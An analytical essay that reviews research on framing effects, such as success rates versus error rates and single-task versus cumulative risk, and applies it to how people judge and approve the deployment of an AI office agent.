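Tversky and Kahneman saw framing effects as a failure of rationality. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they described how people's preferences change when the same problem is worded differently. This violates the principle of invariance, which holds that equivalent descriptions should always lead to the same decision. The principle seems hard to object to, since an agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks will do as much damage whether its supplier reports its successes or its errors.

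Sher and McKenzie replied in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give the reader different information. They set out the argument more fully in a later chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*. The argument has four steps when applied to the approver.

1. The approver never receives the bare fact that the agent fails on 0.5% of tasks. She learns that somebody wrote "0.5% error rate".
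2. People don't choose at random between equivalent sentences. They are more likely to mention errors under some conditions, for example when an agent makes more errors than is usual.
3. By Bayes' theorem, if a sentence is more likely when a condition holds, reading that sentence is evidence for the condition.
4. If the condition matters for the decision, a rational approver should take that evidence into account.

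Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the approver doesn't know what error rate is normal for office agents, and thinks this one is equally likely to be better or worse than most. Suppose also that suppliers report a success rate for 80% of the better agents but only 40% of the worse ones, and an error rate for the rest. If she reads a success rate, the chance that the agent is one of the better ones rises to 67%. If she reads an error rate, it falls to 25%. The wording should therefore change her opinion of the agent, even though both figures report the same test.

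Sher and McKenzie therefore want to replace logical equivalence with information equivalence, which holds only when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of words. The second step is a claim about how people talk, which Sher and McKenzie tested with dice. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black, 83% of people whose die had mostly white sides reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had mostly black sides. People tended to name the colour that had come up more often than expected.

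Another experiment tested whether listeners pick up on this habit. Participants had one full glass and one empty glass, and the experimenters asked them to pour water from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. In a third experiment, people described a research team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to give the success rate if they had read that the team was excellent than if they had read that it was incompetent, although the rate was the same.

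These experiments show that wording can carry information, but not that the information causes the shift in judgment. *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) tested whether it does. Some participants read one of two wordings and wrote down what they took to be normal. Other participants received those guesses together with a full description that favoured neither wording. The guesses alone reproduced the framing effect. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect when judging players, but not when judging medical treatments. If the same is true of AI, approvers who know how often comparable agents fail should react less to the wording.

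Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* that people who read "girls are just as good as boys at math" were more likely than those who read the reverse to say that boys have more natural ability. The sentence implies that boys set the standard. In a sample of 597 American adults, those who were better at spotting such implications were more likely to answer in line with them. By the same logic, "the agent is as accurate as a clerk" makes the clerk the standard, and swapping the two makes the agent the standard.

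The leakage argument supports the direction of the shift but not its size. An approver could be right to think slightly less of an agent after reading an error rate and still overreact. She could also shift for a bad reason, such as an unpleasant association, and end up roughly where a careful reasoner would. The argument is also weaker for risky choices. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe the disease programmes themselves, 81% of those who preferred the sure programme wrote about lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording was therefore evidence of the writer's preference, but Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether this explains the famous framing effect.

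### Reading "200 saved" as "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel raised a different objection in 2014, that people may not read the numbers in the disease problem as exact. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure programme is better than it looks, and if "400 people will die" means at least 400, it is worse. The two versions then describe different outcomes, so it is reasonable to choose differently. Mandel found that most people read the numbers as minimums, and that the framing effect disappeared when the problem stated that they were exact.

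Other evidence counts against Mandel's explanation. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a study by Bohm and Lind, who gave Swedish students both the number saved and the number who would die, and still found a framing effect. Giving both numbers should prevent the "at least" reading that Mandel proposes, because if at least 200 of 600 people survive and at least 400 die, both numbers must be exact.

Approvers have some reason to read reliability figures as minimums, since "99.5% availability" in a service contract often means at least 99.5%. An approver who reads both wordings this way would take "99.5% success" to mean an error rate of 0.5% or lower, and "0.5% errors" to mean 0.5% or higher. Reporting five failures in 1,000 test tasks avoids the ambiguity, because readers are unlikely to take an exact count for a minimum.

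### Who chose the wording

If the approver knows that the developer chose the wording and wants her to sign, she should ignore the wording, because such a developer would report a success rate whether its agent was better or worse than most. In the invented example, the 80% and 40% chances of reporting a success rate both become 100%, so seeing a success rate leaves the chance that the agent is one of the better ones at 50%. The approver should also hesitate to read "99.5%" as "at least 99.5%", because a developer seeking approval would have reported a higher number if it had one.

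People can learn to be suspicious of a speaker's wording. Leong had pairs of students play a game in which one described a cup as full or empty to some degree, and the other guessed whether it was fuller than a hidden cup. When both earned points for a correct guess, listeners guessed "fuller" 76% of the time after a description in terms of fullness and 33% after one in terms of emptiness. When the speaker earned points for wrong guesses, the figures were 51% and 50%. But these listeners knew the speaker wanted them to fail, and found out after every round whether they had guessed correctly. An approver will probably discount the wording less than they did, because she may wait months to learn how an agent performs and because its developer would also suffer if it failed badly.

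If a standard form requires every supplier to fill in a box marked "error rate", an approver learns nothing about a particular agent from that wording. The wording may reflect what worried the form's designers, but that is the same for every agent. Under the leakage argument, an approver who thinks less of the agent because of the wording is making a mistake. Mandel's objection could still apply, because it depends on whether the form makes clear that the number is exact.

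Leong's results suggest that people will make this mistake. In one experiment, 439 students rated a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some were told that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and others that a computer had chosen it at random. The students rated the player higher after reading about shots made, and knowing that a computer had picked the words did not significantly reduce the effect. The effect also did not shrink in a second experiment, in which the speaker could read only one of the two descriptions on a packet of beef because the label was torn. Leong suspects that people infer meaning from wording so automatically that knowing how it was chosen does not stop them. The associative account offers a simpler explanation, which is that "missed" is an unpleasant word regardless of how it was chosen.

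## Experiments comparing success rates with error rates

Most theories predict that an approver who judges the office agent without comparing it to others will think less of it after reading "0.5% errors" than after reading "99.5% success". Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same figure in different words and comparing what they think and do. They ran such tests on medical treatments long before AI systems, and the medical results are more dramatic.

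### Survival and mortality in medicine

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 238 patients, 424 physicians and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Tversky and Kahneman gave the figures for one version in their 1986 paper. Of every 100 patients:

| Still alive | Surgery | Radiation |
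|---|---|---|
| After the treatment itself | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Some participants read these numbers of survivors, and others read the matching numbers of deaths. Among those who read about survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was at least as large among physicians as among patients.

A shift of 26 percentage points is large, but part of the reason for it may not apply to most AI approvals. The wording changed how the two treatments compared. As the ratio-difference principle predicts, ten deaths against none is more striking than 90 survivors against 100, so the mortality figures emphasized the point on which surgery looks worst. An approver would face a similar choice if a new agent was better than the old one over a year but more likely to fail badly in its first week. The office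 agent involves no such trade-off, because it makes fewer errors than its predecessor. The physicians were also choosing a treatment for themselves, whereas an approver mostly accepts risks for other people.

A 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues is closer to judging one system on its own. According to Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged a medical treatment to be more effective, and were readier to recommend it, when they read that it had a "50% success rate" rather than a "50% failure rate". Recommending a treatment is more like approving a deployment than rating the treatment is. But a treatment that fails half the time leaves plenty of room for doubt, and the wording may not matter as much for an agent that fails once in 200 tasks.

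### Choosing a system as a deployer

Hunsicker and colleagues asked people to choose one of three AI systems for an organisation. The more accurate systems were harder to understand. Each participant read about one of four uses: diagnosing the risk of an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

| System | Accuracy wording | Error wording | Transparency |
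|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% accuracy rate | 25% error rate | Full |
| B | 85% accuracy rate | 15% error rate | Partial |
| C | 95% accuracy rate | 5% error rate | None |

The descriptions also restated each percentage as a frequency. Participants who read that system B had an 85% accuracy rate also read that it makes a correct prediction in 85 out of 100 cases, on average. Accuracy rates were restated only as correct predictions and error rates only as incorrect ones, so no participant read both numbers. Still, mentioning 100 cases makes the missing 15 easier to notice, which may have weakened the effect of the wording.

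The researchers expected that reading about errors would make people want to avoid them and so favour the most accurate system. Choices leaned slightly that way, with the odds of choosing a more accurate system 0.81 times as high after the accuracy wording as after the error wording. However, the 95% interval, 0.58 to 1.14, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The published coefficients imply that a participant choosing a medical system without having to justify the choice had a 41% chance of choosing system C after reading error rates and a 36% chance after reading accuracy rates. The interval around the estimated effect gives a range of 29% to 44% for the second figure. The experiment therefore rules out a shift as large as the one in the lung cancer study, at least for this kind of choice, but not a shift of ten percentage points.

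The use of the system mattered more than the wording. Under the model, the same participant reading error rates has a 41% chance of choosing system C in medicine and a 27% chance in hiring. So an approver's view of what the system is for may easily outweigh the wording of its results.

Hunsicker and colleagues also tried to give some participants a little of an approver's responsibility. They told half the participants that they alone were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it, and the other half that their choice would be only one factor in the final decision. Those with sole responsibility seemed to prefer more accurate systems. However, 106 people could not correctly recall which instructions they had received, and the effect was no longer significant when they were excluded, so the researchers decided not to interpret it. A seven-minute online task paying £1.20 probably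 could not reproduce the pressure of signing for a system that might harm patients.

On the next page, participants rated the system they had chosen. The accuracy wording raised competence ratings by 0.17 points (0.28 standard deviations) and trust ratings by 0.18 points (0.23 standard deviations), which psychologists would usually call small effects. The increase in competence ratings matched the difference between the ratings of system A, which is right 75% of the time, and system B, which is right 85% of the time. The difference between B and C was 0.51 points. The comparison with the wording effect is rough because participants picked their own systems, and those who picked A may care less about accuracy.

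Reading error rates may lower trust slightly more than the results suggest. People who read error rates chose slightly more accurate systems, and people who chose more accurate systems trusted them more. This would have offset a little of the loss of trust caused by the wording. The analysis of trust, unlike the analysis of competence, does not adjust for which system people chose.

However, the way the sample was chosen may have made the effect look larger. The researchers excluded 50 people who failed a check on either the wording or the use they had read about. This is a common way to remove inattentive participants, but people who can't remember whether a page mentioned accuracy or errors were probably not much affected by the wording. Busy approvers may also forget which wording they read.

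Participants rated only the system they chose, so we don't know what they thought of the other two. A participant might have found all three acceptable, or picked the least bad because they couldn't refuse them all. An approver may also lack the reassurance that the office agent is already in use elsewhere.

### Following advice from a flawed system

Vicente and Matute measured what people do when an AI system gives them bad advice. In their first experiment, 175 university students (mean age 18.5) pretended to be clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. The students looked at pictures of tissue and judged whether each patient was ill by whether dark or light cells were more common. They had to pass a practice round first, so they knew how to do the task without help.

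An imaginary AI system then recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, always the ones with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to simplify the instructions. Afterwards the students classified 25 more samples without the system, which showed whether they had picked up its mistake.

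| What students read | Students | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample later, without AI | Their estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing | 59 | 29% | 19% | 22% |

According to the abstract, emphasising the risk of errors "more than its accuracy" made people less likely to follow incorrect advice. The averages are consistent with that claim, but the direct comparison between the two wordings doesn't support it. The researchers split the ten misjudged samples into two blocks of five, and the groups differed significantly only in the second block. There, students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who had read nothing (p = .022). The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" had a p-value of .997.

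That p-value makes the two groups seem more alike than they were, because it is corrected for all 36 possible comparisons between three groups at three stages of the experiment. Without the correction it would be about .4, which is still far from significant. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations shows that, over all ten misjudged samples, students who read "80% correct" made errors 7 percentage points more often than those who read "20% wrong". The 95% interval runs from about 5 points less often to 19 points more often. The results are therefore compatible with the error wording having prevented a third of the mistakes, many more, or none.

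The evidence that giving people a figure helps is stronger than the evidence that its wording matters. Both groups that read a figure made fewer errors than the group that read none. In the second block, the difference between "80% correct" and no information was significant before correction (p of about .015) but not after (p = .262). Students without a figure also followed the bad advice more as the task went on, while the other two groups stayed about as cautious as they were at the start.

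The caution had no obvious downside. On samples where the AI was right, all three groups made errors on between 0% and 7%, with no differences between groups. But the task was easy, and students could check every recommendation by looking at the picture. An approver can't check 73,000 future tasks this way, so if she becomes more cautious, she may refuse a good agent.

Students who read "80% correct" guessed the highest error rate, 35%, though they should have guessed the lowest if positive wording makes a system seem more reliable. Students who had read nothing came closest to the true rate, guessing 22%, yet they followed the bad advice most often. So the differences in behaviour can't be explained simply by how often the students thought the AI was wrong.

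The 35% may be so high because some students in that group, having read a figure for correct recommendations, gave their answer as the percentage correct. Their estimates varied far more than those of the other groups, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points against about 14. If seven or eight of the 52 students answered "80" instead of "20", that would explain most of the gap. This is a guess, but the possibility is a reason for caution when a study gives people either the success rate or the error rate and asks them to estimate the other.

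Vicente and Matute's second experiment suggests that stating an error rate may affect people partly by reminding them that AI can make errors. The 198 participants, recruited online, saw no percentages. Half read that AI can help to reduce human error. The other half read the same sentence followed by a warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. While the AI was advising them, participants who had read the warning made errors on about 17% of the samples it misjudged, compared with about 30% for those who had not. The two groups' estimates of the error rate, 24% and 21%, did not differ significantly.

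If the same is true of approvers, the 0.5% might matter less than the word "error" next to it. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because it compared a warning with no warning, not an error rate with a success rate. In a third experiment, people who received AI advice and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI, so the warning reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't remove it.

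### A "low chance of failure"

Suppliers often describe reliability in words rather than numbers. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested such descriptions in a driving simulator with 30 participants, 28 of them students. Each participant took 16 short rides through fog in an automated car. Near the end of each ride, the car reported whether it had detected a pedestrian at the junction and suggested braking or driving on. The participant then had seven seconds to decide.

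Before each ride, a screen showed a message about the car's reliability for five seconds. For a car that gave correct suggestions 75% of the time, the message read either "The system has a relatively high chance of driving task success" or "The system has a relatively low chance of driving task failure". Other participants rode in cars that were right 100% or 50% of the time, with stronger or weaker adjectives in the messages to match. Every participant saw both the positive and the negative wording and was told before each ride that the car came from a different supplier.

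The wording had no significant effect on trust, perceived reliability, or how often participants followed the car's suggestions. Average trust was slightly higher after the negative wording, at 3.56 out of 5 compared with 3.47 (p = .092). Actual reliability made a much larger difference. Trust averaged 4.05 when the car was always right, 3.40 when it was right 75% of the time, and 3.09 when it was right half the time. Participants followed 100%, 76%, and 52% of its suggestions, respectively.

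This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter to approvers. Participants rated each car after riding in it and seeing whether its suggestion was right, which probably influenced them more than a sentence they had read a minute earlier. An approver reads the sentence but may never see the system work. The study was also small, and its analysis treated 480 ratings from 30 people as independent. Every participant saw both wordings, so this probably made the test less able to detect an effect of wording by counting ordinary differences in how trusting people are as noise.

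The wording may also explain the result. "Failure" is an unpleasant word, but "low chance of failure" is reassuring because "low" describes the risk as small. A bare "0.5% error rate" includes no such judgment. An approver who doesn't know whether 0.5% is good for an office agent has to decide for herself, so the word "error" can influence her more.

### Stating a figure and leaving it out

Three other experiments on automated advice compared the wordings, and their results differ. In an experiment by Lacson and colleagues (2005), people looked for a target letter among other letters with help from an automated aid. Vicente and Matute report that whether the aid was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect influenced how people used it. Hunsicker and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Septiari and Goedono in which people were more likely to accept a decision aid's recommendations if they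 had read that it was correct in 8 out of 10 cases rather than incorrect in 2 out of 10.

The third experiment is by Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing*, and later researchers give conflicting accounts of its results. Participants solved a problem with suggestions from an AI system. Some read that the system had 80% accuracy, some read that it had a 20% error rate, and others read nothing about its performance. According to Hunsicker and colleagues, people accepted the suggestions more after reading the accuracy figure than after reading the error rate. According to Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings in this experiment or in a later one.

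In their abstract, Kim and Song report a different comparison. People found the suggestions more reasonable, and accepted them more, when they had read no performance figure. Both later accounts agree on this. The abstract doesn't mention a difference between positive and negative wording. Since the experiment was about framing, a clear difference would have been a main result and would probably have appeared there, so Vicente and Matute's account seems more likely. Both accounts could be right if acceptance was somewhat higher after the positive wording, but not significantly. Either way, the experiment shouldn't count as good evidence that people accept AI advice more readily when they read a success rate.

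The finding about missing figures matches the tissue sample results, where students who had read nothing were the most willing to follow the AI. Hunsicker and colleagues mention that this is likely because people expect automated systems to be nearly perfect. A figure such as 80% then disappoints them, even when it is presented as a success rate. The office agent's 99.5% might not disappoint anyone, and could even reassure an approver who had assumed that AI agents make mistakes all the time.

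This gives suppliers of mediocre products an incentive to leave the figure out. The omission may work on users, who often see no figures and don't miss them. A careful approver would ask for one, but some organisations approve systems without a formal measure of reliability, and their approvers may be in the same position as the students who read no figure.

### Why trust can move when choices don't

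Trust may have fallen while choices stayed the same because the error wording lowered opinions of all three of Hunsicker and colleagues' systems without changing how participants ranked them. Another possible reason is that a small effect can be easier to detect in trust ratings than in choices. A rating based on several questions can pick up a slight change of opinion, while a choice among three systems changes only if the participant was already close to choosing differently.

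Suppose approvers sign whenever their trust in a system is above some level. Suppose also that trust follows a bell curve, and that reading an error rate instead of the matching success rate lowers it by 0.23 standard deviations, as it did for these participants. If 90% of approvers would sign after reading the success rate, about 85% would sign after reading the error rate. If only 50% would sign after the success rate, about 41% would sign after the error rate. The estimated shift is quite uncertain, and across its 95% interval the 85% figure ranges from 81% to 89%.

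These numbers only illustrate how a small change in trust could affect approvals. Real approvers have other reasons to sign or refuse, and the people in the experiment were not approvers. Still, the calculation suggests that wording would matter most in borderline cases. A finding of "no significant effect on choice" also shouldn't be too reassuring, because an effect of this size would change several decisions in every hundred even though most would stay the same.

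Small studies can easily miss the effect of wording on trust. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 250 people in each. Hunsicker and colleagues had nearly that many. Vicente and Matute had 64 and 52 in the two groups that read a figure, so they had about a one-in-four chance of detecting such a shift. The difference they found between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was close to that size, at about 0.23 standard deviations. It isn't statistically significant, but it is as compatible with the effect on trust in the larger study as with no effect.

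A correlation between trust and behaviour across people doesn't show that wording which raises trust will make them follow advice. Among Vicente and Matute's students, those who trusted medical AI more also followed its bad advice more, with a correlation of .37. Some people may both trust AI and follow it because they dislike checking things, which a change of wording wouldn't affect. The students also answered the question about trust after the task, so having followed the advice may have influenced their answers.

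The numbers tested also limit how well these results apply to the office agent. The AI systems described with percentages were right 75% to 95% of the time, and most people would worry about error rates of 5% to 25% however they were worded. Wording might matter less for an error rate of 0.5%, which may seem too small to worry about. It might instead matter more, because "99.5% success" sounds almost like a guarantee and mentioning errors spoils that impression.

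| Experiment | Participants | Wordings compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues | 238 patients, 424 physicians, 491 students | Survivors or deaths | Choice of treatment for oneself | 18% chose radiation after survival figures, 44% after mortality figures |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | 468 people recruited online | 75–95% accuracy or 5–25% errors | Choice among three AI systems | No significant difference; odds ratio 0.81 (0.58 to 1.14) |
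| Hunsicker and colleagues | The same 468 people | The same | Trust and perceived competence | Higher after accuracy wording, by 0.23 and 0.28 standard deviations |
| Vicente and Matute | 175 students, of whom 116 read a figure | "80% correct" or "20% wrong" | Errors when the AI's advice was wrong | 20% after "correct", 13% after "wrong"; not significant |
| Li and colleagues | 30 people, mostly students | Chance of success or chance of failure, in words | Trust and following the car's suggestions | No significant difference; trust slightly higher after failure wording |

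## Experiments comparing single-use risk with cumulative risk

The office agent's 0.5% error rate and its 63% chance of failing at least once in a day describe the same performance, but the second figure sounds far more alarming. Researchers have compared single-use and cumulative figures since the 1970s, using car trips, floods and gambles rather than AI systems. Their participants were mostly students or people recruited online, so the results are only a rough guide to how people who approve AI deployments would respond.

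### Seat belts

In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts work. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) suspected that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. The researchers estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. They argued that people can worry about only so many things and tend to ignore risks this small. In a farm management game they had run earlier, 73% of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 45% insured against a 1% chance of losing $49,500. The average loss and the premium were the same in both cases.

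Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, these risks add up to a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of a disabling injury, if accidents are independent. Slovic and colleagues showed either the single-trip figures or the 50-year figures to 79 people, mostly students who had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper.

| | One trip | 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident | 1 in 3.5 million | 1% |
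| Chance of a disabling injury | 1 in 100,000 | 33% |
| Argument that came with the figures | Belts are "just not necessary" | Belts are "quite important" |
| Expected to change their use of belts | 10% | 39%, all of them upwards |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

Before reading the figures, the two groups gave similar answers about how well belts work and how often they wore them. Expected belt use differed by 29 points, but with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 48 points.

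The arguments are a bigger problem than the sample size. One group read that wearing a belt was unlikely to be worth the effort, and the other that it was likely to be. The first message gave people little reason to wear belts more, whatever the figures, so the study can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice. Both groups later read both messages, and 80% found the lifetime version more convincing, but that comparison has the same flaw. An approver may also see figures mixed with arguments, since a supplier who reports a per-task risk will probably add that failures are rare.

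Slovic and colleagues warned that the new attitudes might not last or lead to action. Schwalm and Slovic followed up on this warning in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials* (1982), a study of 285 people aged 18 to 23. Four groups watched or listened to a short message in which an announcer told drivers that they would make more than 45,000 trips in a lifetime and that one in three of them would suffer a serious injury. A fifth group received every version of the message and then phoned in 16 times over the next month to hear it again. The other three groups watched a seat-belt film without risk figures, watched a film about drunk driving, or received no message.

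A man posing as a parking attendant noted which participants were wearing seat belts when they arrived and left, both on the first visit and a month later.

| Group | Reported wearing belts more often after a month | Rise in observed belt use, first arrival to last departure |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime-risk message (four groups) | 17% | 1 to 16 points |
| Lifetime-risk message, repeated all month | 31% | 17 points |
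| Seat-belt film without risk figures | 9% | 17 points |
| Drunk-driving film | 14% | 19 points |
| No message | 6% | 24 points |

Participants' reports suggested that the lifetime figures helped, especially when repeated, but the attendant's notes don't support this. Belt use rose from 14% to 29% overall, and rose most among people who had received no message. The groups had only about 35 people each, so much of the difference between them is probably due to chance. Schwalm and Slovic suggest that participants may have guessed what the attendant was doing, or that a questionnaire about accidents was enough to make them think about the risk.

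A month later, 87% of people in the four groups that had received the message on the first visit correctly recalled the one-in-three figure. An approver could likewise remember a cumulative risk accurately without changing their decision. The trial provides little evidence about wording, because no group was told the risk of a single trip.

### One year or thirty years of flood risk

Six online experiments in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* (2020), with almost 10,000 participants in total, came closer to testing the effect of the number alone. In the basic version, participants owned an imaginary house and chose each year whether to buy flood insurance for 450 talers, an invented currency, or take a 1% chance of a flood costing 45,000. Some read that the chance of a flood was 1% in a year, and others read that the chance of at least one flood in 30 years was 26%, which is the same risk.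 Neither group received advice. Participants made the choice 15 times and found out after each year whether a flood had occurred. One in 100 played for real money, with up to $95 at stake.

In four of the experiments, the 30-year figure raised the share of people who chose protection in the first round by 12 to 17 percentage points. In a fifth, with people from flood-prone American counties, the rise was only 6 points. About 72% of the participants in that experiment who read only the yearly figure bought insurance, so there were fewer people left to persuade. A third group in the same experiment read both figures. Their purchases fell between those of the other two groups, but the planned analysis found no significant difference from either.

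The period did not need to be long to raise purchases. Compared with the 1% yearly figure, a 5% chance over five years raised them by 14 points and an 87% chance over 200 years raised them by 17. The difference between the two increases was not significant. People may ignore 1% but not 5%. They also made some allowance for the length of the period, though not nearly enough. In the sixth experiment, a 63% chance of a flood raised purchases by about 42 points compared with a 1% chance when both applied to ten years, and by 21 points when both applied to 200 years. The effect only halved, even though a 63% chance implies a yearly risk 19 times smaller over 200 years (0.5%) than over ten (9.5%).

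The extra caution was not necessarily wise. In most of the experiments the premium equalled the average loss, so buyers could expect to break even on average. One experiment also included a premium of 1,000 talers against an average loss of 350. Fewer people bought at that price, but the 30-year figure raised purchases by about as much as before. It made people more willing to pay for protection whether or not it was worth the money. A yearly failure figure could similarly lead an approver to refuse a good agent as well as a bad one.

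Participants who read about the risk over five or ten years bought noticeably less insurance just after that period ended, as if the danger were over. Similarly, an approver who reads that an agent has a 5% chance of a serious failure in its first six months might relax the checks in the seventh month, even though the risk is the same.

These results are good evidence that a cumulative figure alone can make people more cautious. The effect may be quite different in size for AI agents, which do far more tasks than there are years in a mortgage. An approver might be alarmed that the office agent is almost certain to fail within a week, or might dismiss this because any busy system will fail sometimes.

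### Mistakes in adding up risk

An approver who reads only the 0.5% error rate has to work out the daily risk herself. In 1997, the psychologist James Doyle studied how people estimate cumulative risk, and McCloy and colleagues describe the results. In one problem, a natural hazard had a 0.5% chance of hitting a house in a year, and participants estimated the chance that it would hit at least once over periods of up to 50 years. In problems of this kind, 16% of people failed to see that the chance keeps rising with time, compared with 28% in similar problems about contraception.

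Most of the other participants did some arithmetic, but nobody used the correct method. The most common approach was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gave some people probabilities above 100%. The example of the office agent's day shows how far the result of multiplying can be from the correct answer.

| Method | Chance of at least one failure in 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| Assume the risk stays the same | 0.5% |
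| Correct calculation, for independent failures | 63% |
| Multiply 0.5% by 200 | 100% |

Multiplying the risk per task by the number of tasks gives the average number of failures, which is close to the probability of at least one failure when that probability is small. If an agent that does 200 tasks a day pays the wrong supplier in one task out of 20,000, multiplying gives a daily risk of 1%, which is almost correct. Over a year it gives 365%, but the correct figure is 97%.

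People make errors in both directions, so it is hard to predict whether an approver who works out the cumulative risk herself will be too strict or too lenient. Two approvers given the same error rate could reach opposite decisions because one multiplied it by the workload and the other didn't consider the workload.

McCloy and colleagues found that people work out cumulative risk much better when someone takes them through the problem in steps. In their first experiment, 37 people, mostly undergraduates, solved problems such as one about a village where 30% of people catch an eye infection each year. Of 1,000 villagers, 700 should still be uninfected after the first year, 490 after the second, and 343 after the third. Participants whose questions focused at each step on the people who had escaped so far got 22 out of 24 answers right on average, compared with about 15 for those whose questions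 kept referring to all 1,000 villagers. Stating the risk as "30 out of every 100 people" instead of 30% made no reliable difference.

The typical errors were to subtract 300 people every year, which leaves only 100 uninfected after three years, or to assume that the number uninfected stayed at 700. In a second experiment, 58 students estimated how many people would fall ill at least once. Focusing on those still unharmed had the same benefit.

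The same reasoning works for the office agent. Out of 1,000 days, about 995 will be free of failures after the first task, 990 after the second, and 367 after all 200. But nobody will work through 200 steps by hand, so an approver who doesn't know the formula depends on the supplier to do the calculation and choose the period.

### When the longer view should reassure

Considering many uses together made people more cautious about floods, but it can also make them less cautious. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, found that people sometimes reject a gamble they could play once but accept it if they can play it repeatedly, as Samuelson's colleague did. They also found that people tend to judge a gamble on its own when it is singled out from a larger set, and that physicians make different choices when they consider cases one by one than when they consider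 them together. Of all these participants, physicians are probably the most like approvers, because their decisions affect other people and they face similar cases repeatedly.

*Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* points out that one bet and many bets are objectively different prospects, so a person can accept 100 bets but refuse one without showing a framing effect. A clean test gives everyone the same series of bets and varies only whether they consider the bets singly or together. For the office agent, the series of tasks is the right thing to judge, because the approver cannot approve just one task.

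Whether the series should look better or worse than the single task depends mainly on the average result. Over many independent tasks, the expected total gain or loss grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while random variation typically grows only with the square root of that number. The chance of ending up worse off therefore shrinks towards zero if the average task is beneficial and grows towards certainty if it is harmful.

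Suppose again that the agent saves two minutes on every task. If a failure takes a clerk 20 minutes to fix, the office gains an average of 1.9 minutes per task. If a failure takes ten hours to fix, because someone has to recover a payment from the wrong supplier, the office loses an average of one minute per task.

| Cost of a failure | Chance of a net loss of time on one task | In a day | In a year |
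|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.5% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 hours | 0.5% | 63% | Practically certain |

The per-task figure is the same in both rows, although the agent saves the office time in one and loses it time in the other. When each failure wastes little time, the agent would have to fail 21 times in a day for the office to lose time overall. An approver who reads that the agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once a day might refuse it, even though the office will almost certainly be better off that day. When each failure wastes a lot of time, the agent still succeeds on 99.5% of tasks, and the overall loss becomes apparent only over a longer period.

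The chance of at least one failure is therefore a good measure if one failure is enough to cause serious trouble, but a poor one if failures do little harm and the benefits outweigh it. If a wrong payment bankrupts the company, for example, there are no later tasks to make up for it, so an approver should care a great deal about the chance of a single such failure over the whole period of use, even if the agent saves time on an average day.

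### Learning from runs that go well

Participants in the flood experiments read about a risk. People who instead learn about a risk by using a system and seeing what happens often make a different decision. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people who read the odds give rare events too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, while people who learn from experience give them too little. The researchers examined two possible causes, which were that people rely on small samples and that they give recent results too much weight.

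Small samples often contain no rare events, and some researchers have argued that this explains the whole effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) tested this with 121 students. The students chose between a small chance of a large prize, such as a 10% chance of $40, and a large chance of a smaller one. The researchers had adjusted the smaller prize so that each student liked the two options about equally. Some students read the odds before choosing. Others saw no odds, but drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, one at a time, and could keep a tally.

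Students chose the long shot 56% of the time after reading the odds, but 38% of the time after drawing every ball, even though they had then seen every outcome. The rare event in this experiment was a prize, so giving it too little weight made the students more cautious. If the rare event is a failure, underweighting it should make people take more risks. The effect may not be universal, since Barron and Ursino cite an experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues that found no underweighting of rare events after experience.

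Asking people how likely a failure is may not reveal how much weight they give it when they decide. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* reports that people can overestimate how often a rare event happens and still choose as if it were less likely than it is, even when they are given an accurate description of its frequency. An approver might say that an agent will probably make a serious mistake soon, but still approve the deployment as if that were unlikely.

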